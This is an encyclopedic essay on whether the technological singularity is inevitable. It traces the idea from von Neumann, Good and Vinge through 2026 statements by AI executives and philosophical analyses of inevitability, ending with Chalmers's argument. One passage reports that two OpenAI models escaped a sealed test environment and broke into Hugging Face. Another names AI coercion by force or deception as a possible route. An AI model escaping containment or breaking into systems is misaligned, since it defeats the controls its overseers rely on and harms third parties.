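# Is the technological singularity inevitable? Human choice, AI coercion and gradual integration

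## What the singularity is and where the claim of inevitability comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence so quickly that people can neither control nor foresee what follows. The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement: if each generation of AI designs a better one, machine intelligence could rise very rapidly. Writers call this rise an intelligence explosion. Its expected end point is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable human at nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians developed the idea of the singularity in the 1950s and 1960s, and science-fiction writers helped spread it. In 2026, leading figures at several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. Some people who expect it also claim that nobody can prevent it.

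### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The first known use of "singularity" in connection with technological progress is a second-hand report of a remark by John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial written for fellow mathematicians, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity, so the phrase suits a breakdown of order better than growth without limit. Ulam mentioned no intelligent machines. In the preceding sentence, he reported von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests might change and that "the present curiosities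 in science may cease", which suggests that von Neumann did not think progress was unstoppable.

The idea that machines would surpass people arose separately. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of such ideas. Later writers kept returning to an argument by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

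*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, though quotations often omit this condition.

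Good used "unquestionably" for a conditional claim, that an intelligence explosion would follow if an ultraintelligent machine were built. He did not treat the building of the machine as certain, only as "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He also thought people had good reason to hurry, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. If people built the first such machine, and it is better than they are at building machines, then it can presumably improve on their work at least once. But the definition does not guarantee that the improvements would continue, or that they would come quickly.

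Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had proposed a way to build the machine, starting with one that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would produce the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would produce that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also saw ways it could fail. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving the world with machines that translate, retrieve information and write uninspired poetry at great speed, although he bet against this. A selfish machine might also not want to replace itself with a better one. His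 remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

The modern claim of inevitability and much of the word's popularity go back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who addressed a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology was about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that these entities would make progress much faster and create still more intelligent entities in still less time. He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what-ifs" in their heads. A mind that ran those simulations much faster still would differ from people roughly as people differ from other animals.

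Vinge described the singularity as the point where "our old models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction authors had met it first, as an opaque wall across the future, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not know. He named four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought having several routes was itself a reason for confidence that it would happen. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing within thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Both of Good's dates have passed, and Vinge's range ends in about four years.

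Vinge considered that the singularity might never happen. Machine minds might be impossible, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued in different ways. Or the brain might have as much as ten billion times the computing power of 1992 hardware, in which case hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s before producing a machine mind. But he didn't think a possible singularity could be prevented: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". A government that forbade an advance would only hand it to a rival. Further on, he called the singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. But he added that people are the initiators, and that since even the largest avalanche starts with something small, they have some freedom over how it starts.

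### Four senses of one word

Since then writers have used "singularity" for at least four things. The loosest is accelerating change, the sense most people associate with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and further acceleration until humans and computers essentially merge around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He repeated both dates in 2024. The second is Vinge's horizon of prediction, beyond which people today cannot say what will happen. The third, Good's intelligence explosion, is a claim about a mechanism, AI designing better AI, and does not by itself settle how much anyone could foresee.

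The fourth sense is the literal one from mathematics, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches such a point, because a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite on every date. For a true singularity, the doublings have to come faster and faster. If the first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

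These senses can conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends his trend lines unchanged past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. This conflicts with Vinge's view, under which the old models fail at that point and give no basis for extending the lines, and with Good's, under which the lines should bend sharply upwards.

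In a forecast from October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, presented several scenarios for the American economy in 2030. The figures appear in 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on his lecture. Without an added boost from AI, the economy would grow by about 2% a year and reach $33.5 trillion. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over complex scientific work and recursive self-improvement sets off a singularity. Output would then be 32.4% higher, at about $44.4 trillion, and growth would reach 15.4% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in a little under five years.

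Such a future would count as accelerating change, and its assumptions include Good's mechanism. It would not be a mathematical singularity, since 15.4% growth on $44 trillion is finite. It also fits Vinge's horizon badly, because economists who estimate total output to the nearest tenth of a trillion dollars are still using their old models, whether or not they should be.

From here on, an unqualified "singularity" means an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence, which the philosopher David Chalmers treated in 2010 as the core sense of the word. Nothing in it has to become infinite, and people might foresee a good deal of it. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026), a research scientist at Google DeepMind, distinguishes four pathways to superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual work.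 The pathways are larger models with more data, shifts to a new technological paradigm, better coordination among AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Only the last is the one Good described. If one of the others sufficed, the world could reach superintelligence without an explosion, so showing that superintelligence is inevitable would not be enough to show that the singularity is.

### The declarations of 2026

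On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself and set off progress that may be hard to control. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, made much the same claim on X. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

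In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman described a gradual transformation, with no sharp threshold, in which ever better AI becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Kurzweil's version, which involves an unmistakable break, with Altman's, in which the change begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. The problem with the gradual version is that almost any new capability can count as a further sign that the singularity has arrived, and it is hard to say what would be evidence against that.

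Clark made a more careful case on 17 October, in a lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up. Clark believed that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He cited AI's core insights into longstanding mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch using AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He said researchers at Anthropic were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

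Clark quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," and expected only a glut of technical riches without it. Most of Clark's examples show AI speeding up science, which is the first of the four senses. The core sense depends on AI's contribution to building its own successors. Clark said that this too was under way. The tenfold rise in code is evidence that AI has made building AI faster, but it does not show how much of that work AI could do alone.

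Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, was more cautious, saying on a Stanford University podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". The phrase suggests that the singularity has begun but that most of it is still to come.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney had already answered Altman in July, in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They wrote that in a singularity, a system repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. They found neither in present systems. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a smarter model requires another training run, with new data curated by people, thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter granted that models help to improve parts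 of their own systems, for instance by generating training data or writing code, but said that people always start the process. They called the question of whether AI exceeds human intelligence meaningless, because no single scale measures both. AI far outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can manage.

The point about fixed parameters is sound for the systems it describes, but Good's argument only needs a machine that can design another machine, not one that rewrites itself while running. If each round requires a new training run started by people, AI is still helping to build better AI. The human role matters for a different reason, which is that people could decline to start the next round. The objection about the ladder does not apply to Good's argument either, because he compared machines and people activity by activity and required the machine to outperform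 people at all of them. If a child can do things that AI cannot, then ultraintelligence in his sense has not arrived, but that does not make the comparison meaningless.

By December Altman was again describing the singularity as a future event. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that on a podcast released on 6 December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". He said that governments would have to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well, so he expected that limits would be needed on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go".

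But if the July announcement was right and the singularity has begun, "inevitable" can only mean that nobody can now stop it before it reaches superintelligence. Altman's call for limits makes little sense unless he thinks somebody still can. Clark likewise spoke to the IMF of "foresight and restraint" and of choices still to make about AI's continued development. A process in its early stages may run into Good's ceiling, or people may halt it. By contrast, a small push is enough to start Vinge's avalanche, and nobody can stop it after that.

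Which of these AI resembles depends partly on how the singularity would come about. Under human choice, people knowingly build and adopt ever stronger AI, alone or in competition with one another. Under AI coercion, AI systems bring about the singularity against human will, by force, threat or deception. Under gradual integration, people come to rely on AI, or join their minds to it, in many small steps that add up to the singularity without anyone having decided on it.

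## What it means to call a future event inevitable

People who call the singularity inevitable seldom say by when it must happen or who would be unable to stop it. In the blog post *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) objects that "inevitable" without a time limit covers the whole future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. He proposes "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. One could then claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. If ten years passed without superintelligence, the second claim would be false. Its arrival alone would not show that nobody could have stopped it.

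### Dates, actors and options

An event is inevitable by a given date, for a given group of actors, if it happens by that date whichever option the group takes. An option here is a whole course of action, and everyone outside the group responds to it as they really would.

A later date makes the claim more likely to be true, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Including more actors makes it less likely to be true, because people can do things together that none of them can do alone. If one researcher resigns from an AI company, a colleague takes over and the company loses perhaps a week. If the whole company shuts down, its rivals hire the staff. If one large country bans the work, some of it moves abroad, which could take years. If every country bans it and enforces the ban, nobody is left to take over. So superintelligence by 2040 might be inevitable for each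 researcher, company and state acting alone, but not for all states acting together.

Whether an event is inevitable depends on which options count as open, and that is hard to settle. If everything physically possible counts, then people could switch off every large data centre next week, and superintelligence is not inevitable for humanity as a whole, at least while people still control the switches. A stricter standard counts only options whose consequences the actors could bear. Some people go further and count only what governments are politically likely to do, but this makes the claim nearly true by definition, because anything governments are unlikely to prevent becomes inevitable. A government may be unlikely to do something only because it doesn't want to, even though the option is open.

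The philosopher Monroe Beardsley's *Inevitability in History* (1971) addresses the same difficulty with past events. Some historians would say that the Tet offensive, the surprise attack on South Vietnamese cities in early 1968, made the withdrawal of American troops inevitable. On Beardsley's analysis, they mean that, because of the offensive, nothing opponents of the withdrawal had the power to do would have prevented it. The withdrawal still depended on somebody wanting it and giving the orders. Beardsley thought it confused to conclude that nothing in history is inevitable from the fact that the people who wanted an event might have changed their minds.

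The claim that superintelligence is inevitable becomes more plausible if the only actors considered are its opponents. It then means that they cannot stop superintelligence, given that others want to build it. But the opponents could try to change the builders' minds or get a law passed against them, so the claim also implies that every such attempt would fail.

Beardsley noticed that people who call an event inevitable tend to leave out extreme ways of preventing it. Someone who says that a candidate's blunders made a rival's victory inevitable is not thinking of assassination. He warned that this habit can make history look more inevitable than it was. He also pointed out that claims of inevitability are strong, since a single action that would have prevented the event is enough to refute one. To support them, historians need generalisations, which they get from similar cases (he mentions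 the French in Algeria) and from what they know about how politicians behave when they expect to lose. There has been no earlier singularity, so support for calling one inevitable has to come mostly from the known behaviour of companies, states and researchers.

### Four test cases

Tomorrow's sunrise is inevitable whichever actors we consider and whatever counts as an option, because nobody can stop the Earth turning. A person's death is inevitable by a late enough date. No one on record has reached 123, so a forty-year-old who can rely only on present medicine is certain to die within a century, but not certain to die within a week.

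The spread of nuclear weapons is a less clear case. A Soviet bomb within fifteen years of 1945 was probably inevitable, in the sense that the United States could not have prevented it alone without going to war. A world with dozens of nuclear powers by 2000 was not inevitable, though many people expected one. Borretti recalls that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all once wanted the bomb, and that even a country as poor as North Korea managed to build it. He thinks the case for inevitability was stronger for nuclear weapons than it is for AI. He counts only two companies at the AI frontier (leaving out Google), both in one city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. Because frontier AI is so expensive, few parties would have to agree to a halt, but only until the cost falls far enough for others to take over.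 His argument is therefore stronger against a claim about the next five years than against one about the next fifty.

In an arms race between two states, each may prefer to arm regardless of what the other does. The race is then inevitable as long as each state acts alone, but the two could end it by agreement. Vinge remarked that a government that forbids an advance only hands it to a rival. This applies to governments acting alone and does not settle what they could do together.

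### Probable, predictable, irreversible and possible

A forecaster who gives superintelligence by 2040 a 90% chance might think it 90% likely whatever anyone does. Or they might think it is certain unless the major powers agree to prevent it and impossible if they do, and give such an agreement a 10% chance. Both views produce the same forecast, because a forecast averages over what people might do, but on the second view the outcome depends on a choice that people have yet to make. To judge whether an event is inevitable, one has to check whether its probability is still close to one under the option that makes it least likely.

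Being predictable is also different from being inevitable. A waiter may know what a regular customer will order, even though the customer is free to order something else. Nobody can prevent a large earthquake on an active fault or predict when it will come. Vinge treated the singularity somewhat like the earthquake in his first published statement on it, in 1983. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that he was more confident that it would come than about the process that would cause it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted".

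Nobody can undo an irreversible event, but it may have been easy to prevent. Superintelligence could well be like this. A process may also pass a point of no return before it is complete, as Vinge's avalanche does. Beardsley observed that every event becomes inevitable in its last instant, which is trivial, so the interesting cases are events that became inevitable well before they happened.

An event is possible if it happens under at least one of the options people have, and inevitable only if it happens under all of them. Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can happen therefore needs a further assumption. One candidate is that the event has some minimum chance p of happening in every year, whatever people do. The chance that it has still not happened after n years is then at most (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero. If the chance is exactly 1% every year, the event has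 about a 10% chance of happening within a decade, 63% within a century and 99% within five centuries. But this argument depends on the minimum. If people got better at prevention, so that the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of the event ever happening would stay below 2%.

### Insensitivity to initial conditions

Few historical events would have happened under every option, so it helps to treat inevitability as a matter of degree. In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues that the less sensitive an event is to initial conditions, the more necessary and less contingent it is. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, whereas a pencil balanced on its point may fall in any direction. Both obey the same laws of physics, so the difference doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism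 in History of Science*, a Leiden dissertation, makes the same point in terms of paths. Asking whether we were bound to end up where we are means asking whether most of the possible paths lead here.

How necessary an event looks depends on how one describes it. Bakaiev, in a master's thesis on counterfactual history, compares a war between the European powers early in the twentieth century with a war that begins on 28 July 1914. Far more causes could have produced the first than the second. Similarly, superintelligence by some means this century is easier to defend as inevitable than superintelligence through an intelligence explosion. Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, concludes that necessity is always relative and belongs to our explanations of history, not to history itself. Necessity need not be a matter of taste, however. In *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical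 reasoning* (2016), Ben-Menahem argued that statements about what would have happened depend on the description, but that evidence can still count for or against them.

Bakaiev also uses the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to illustrate backup causes. Six assassins were waiting for him in Sarajevo, and Gavrilo Princip killed him after others had failed. His death was more likely with six assassins than with one, but he would have escaped them all if he had cancelled his visit. Likewise, having many AI companies makes superintelligence less sensitive to the failure of any one of them, but offers much less protection against a shortage or a law that affects them all.

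Insensitivity is also not quite the same as inevitability for a set of actors. Smallpox survived for many centuries under every kind of government and economy, so it was highly insensitive to ordinary variation in human affairs, but a deliberate worldwide vaccination campaign ended it. Conversely, an asteroid strike may depend on a tiny difference in an orbit millions of years ago, yet people without rockets could do nothing about it. If a trend has continued through wars and depressions, that is good evidence that accidents won't stop it, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people tried to stop it.

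### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology leaves people few real options, because it develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The economist Heilbroner gave this view a careful and partial defence in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He believed that technologies of production arrive in a fixed order, so a society cannot reach the steam mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity.

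He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Technology seldom leaps ahead; for example, nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict roughly what will be technically possible in twenty-five or even fifty years. He thought the order in which technologies appear depends on what people know and what they can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and an industry based on steam had to wait for better metalworking.

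Even if technologies can only appear in a certain order, that order doesn't determine when the later ones will appear, or whether they will appear at all. A society with electricity may never develop nuclear power, even if nuclear power requires electricity. Heilbroner limited his thesis to societies interested in developing such technology, and some of his own examples are inventions that were not widely adopted until long after they first appeared. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone used one to run a mill. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but caught on in neither country for lack of government interest and market stimulus.

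Simultaneous invention shows that the date of a discovery usually depends little on any one inventor. However, rival inventors often live in societies that reward people for pursuing the same discoveries, so their success is poor evidence of what would happen if the rewards stopped. Simultaneous invention therefore gives only weak support to stronger versions of determinism, such as the view of the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize that full automation will come whatever people choose.

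Heilbroner was more guarded about whether a technology determines the society that uses it. He recommended a "soft determinism", under which computers would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats but might bring either capitalists or commissars. He also thought determinism was a problem specific to a historical period when markets and science had set technical change loose but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. If he was right, people have few options partly because they have not yet built the institutions that would give them more.

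Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reprinted Heilbroner's article in a collection that also includes an essay by the political scientist Bruce Bimber. Bimber separated three ideas that go under the name of technological determinism:

- **Normative:** a society lets efficiency and productivity crowd out its other standards, until technology seems to run itself.
- **Unintended consequences:** inventions have effects that nobody foresaw or can control.
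- **Nomological:** the laws of nature and the existing state of technology permit only one future, whatever people think or want.

Bimber argued that only the nomological version counts as technological determinism. A society can abandon a norm it has adopted, and an unforeseen effect may still be avoidable. Vinge's appeal to human competitiveness fits the normative version best, since it concerns what people value and how they respond to one another. It therefore needs a further argument that people could not change the rules they compete under.

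### Berlin's and Popper's objections

In a 1953 lecture, "Historical Inevitability", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked the idea that vast impersonal forces govern history. He argued that people who truly believed in determinism would have to stop praising and blaming one another as they now do, and that hardly anyone who professes it has faced what that would involve. He did not try to disprove determinism itself. He also distrusted writers who treat "history" or "the age" as an agent, because this hides the people who made the decisions.

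Berlin's point about praise and blame applies to claims that all history is necessary, but it does little to undermine a claim that one event will happen by a certain date. A doctor who says that a patient will die within a month is not denying that people have free will. Beardsley thought that even if determinism is true, historians could usefully distinguish inevitable events from others, because determinism means that every event has causes, not that every event would have happened whatever people did. But Berlin's complaint about impersonal agents does apply to a dated forecast if its only support is that progress demands the result.

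Borretti makes a similar complaint about the idea that humanity is destined to build superintelligence. He says the same trends would equally support futures that exclude it, such as one in which people upload their minds to computers. These futures may not exclude each other, since Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines, but Borretti is right that the trends don't show which future will follow.

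Karl Popper argued more formally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, because predicting the content of a future discovery would mean making the discovery now. Popper allowed that some social predictions are still possible, such as predictions of what will follow under stated conditions.

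Popper's argument concerns what anyone can know, so it cannot show that the singularity is avoidable. How much it weakens a dated forecast depends on what superintelligence still requires. If larger versions of present systems would be enough, a forecaster mainly has to estimate money, chips and electricity, and the argument hardly matters. If superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had, nobody can know the date. Forecasters can still extrapolate from how fast researchers have solved past problems, without knowing what the solutions will be.

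Popper also objected to such extrapolation because a trend, unlike a law, continues only while the conditions behind it continue. Fisher and Severini describe an early example of extrapolating from a trend. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended it to thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Of all these objections, the one about trends most weakens claims with a date, because the date often comes from a trend.

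### "It will happen anyway"

Some people believe superintelligence will come some day and conclude that we may as well build it now. Borretti compares this to saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" The conclusion doesn't follow, because the date can matter a great deal. People who know they will die still see doctors and write wills.

In a better version of the reasoning, superintelligence is inevitable within a few years and it matters who builds it, so a company that trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to try to be first. Borretti attributes this reasoning to AI executives and rejects the premise that superintelligence is inevitable. Even if that premise is true, the argument depends on the builder being able to affect the outcome, so its supporters cannot also say that nothing anyone does makes a difference.

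Others infer that if an outcome is inevitable, nobody is responsible for it. Sally Wyatt, who studies the social side of technology, objected that technological determinism "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use", in a passage quoted in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019). The inference from inevitability to a lack of responsibility is at least partly mistaken. Bakaiev describes two snipers and one victim, where the second sniper will shoot only if the first fails. The first sniper hits the victim, who would have died anyway, but nobody would acquit the sniper on that ground. Similarly, an engineer who says "if I don't build it, someone else will" may be right about the outcome but is still one of the people who built it.

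Inevitability excuses people who had no means of preventing an event, so someone who took no part in building superintelligence and could not have stopped it is not to blame for it. The same excuse does not automatically apply to groups. If the companies building superintelligence could all have stopped together, they may share responsibility for an outcome that none of them could have prevented alone.

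### How the belief can help to make itself true

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on views about history than on technical facts. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider it certain, and weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely. Weak sceptics will make long-run forecasts about technology but disagree about the rate of change, while strong sceptics doubt that such forecasts can be useful. Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the dispute must take a position on three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we could recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will outpace the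 obstacles to it.

Kurzweil had a long quarrel with Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data he had used. Kurzweil sees exponential growth where Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off. Both assume that history follows some curve. Surveys of experts don't entirely avoid the problem. Bostrom relied on them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but Fisher and Severini note that one of the surveys had a response rate of 31%, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

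They probably overstate how hard it is to test these questions against evidence. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92%. He offered the figure only as a rough illustration, but it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Claims that give dates can be tested in the same way.

Fisher and Severini's most important point about inevitability is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Companies and states that think AGI is bound to come have a strong reason to get there first. Suppose two companies would each build AGI only if they expected the other to. If both believe that AGI is inevitable, both will build it and each can point to the other as proof, even though neither would have built it if both had expected restraint.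 The belief can only have this effect if the companies' choices affect the outcome, so AGI was not inevitable for the two of them together when they started.

Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives a historical example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which set out to build the bomb before Germany could, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Somebody might well have built an atomic bomb later anyway, but the belief that Germany was racing to build one probably brought the date forward.

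## Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion and what it leaves open

The most careful argument that superintelligence is coming does not conclude that it is inevitable. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines and set it out in premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
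2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence, absent defeaters.

Chalmers argued from three premises, which he called equivalence, extension and amplification, that there will be superintelligence before too long unless something (a "defeater") prevents it. By human-level AI he meant AI at least as intelligent as an average person. By superintelligence he meant AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

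A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition is narrow because the argument's conclusion would be trivial if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater. A worldwide ban on AI research is a defeater because it would stop people from building systems they are able to build. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would show that one of the premises is false, rather than count as a defeater.

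In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium on the paper. Awret (2012), the guest editor, summarised it in *Introduction*. In a reply also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted 26 contributions. About four endorsed the singularity wholeheartedly, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

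### Reaching the human level

One of Chalmers's two arguments for human-level AI starts from the claims that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so an emulated brain would count as human-level AI even if, as Searle and the philosopher Ned Block have argued, it might have no mind. Penrose and others hold that brains do something no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that if brains use an unusual physical process, engineers could use it too. The argument would fail if a nonphysical process that nobody can reproduce affects how people behave, but he saw little evidence for one.

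In the symposium, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain may be too complex to emulate. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought that intelligence depends on having a body and surroundings. Chalmers replied that a simulation could eventually include all of this. He allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for any remaining structure in the brain, and a third century for the body and its environment. He admitted that these were rough, intuitive estimates. They may be good enough for a claim about the coming centuries, but they don't support a prediction of superintelligence by 2035.

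His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers who can plan should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the evolution of intelligence on Earth is weak evidence of how hard it is to evolve, because all observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Chalmers still took the argument from evolution seriously, but decided to rely mainly on the argument from emulation.

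### Going beyond it

Chalmers's step from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human relied on products improving once they exist. He called a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at sex doesn't make people's babies more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

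The argument from brain emulation, which Chalmers relied on most for human-level AI, gives the least support for this step. A perfect emulation of an average brain is only as intelligent as an average person, and making a copy more accurate won't take it beyond that level. Chalmers recognised this and expected emulated brains to help people find an extendible method, for instance by running on faster hardware or in large groups. He also mentioned enhancing human brains, but thought this would at best be a first stage.

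The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that this step needs only a small extension, enough to pass the most intelligent human. That would be impossible only if people were already at or near the maximum, and he thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there. Years later, in a debate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he described all the human minds that have ever existed as "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds (Chalmers and Dennett, in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*). This makes a ceiling at the human level look like an odd coincidence, though it doesn't show that people can reach the rest of the space.

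The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence, because a machine with the powers of an ordinary computer cannot create one that computes things no ordinary computer can. But superintelligence does not require that kind of power. If human brains are ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same computational class, and Chalmers saw no reason to think that Einstein was as intelligent as a member of that class can be.

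### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supported the amplification premise with an induction over generations of AI. In his argument, AI₁ is the first AI more intelligent than any human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ is a better designer than AI₀, so it can create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. AI₂ can create an AI₃ that exceeds it by at least δ, and so on. Since the steps never get smaller than δ, enough of them add up to superintelligence. For example, if each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

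The induction depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers gave little direct evidence for the thesis. He suggested that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to more than a 10% increase in the next generation. He also wrote that even among people, a relatively small difference in design capacity leads to a large difference in what they design. His example was Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made two objections to this example. The first is that it comes from the start of computing, when the easy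 discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that the same rate of return could last for many generations. The second is that Chalmers confused intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little historical evidence.

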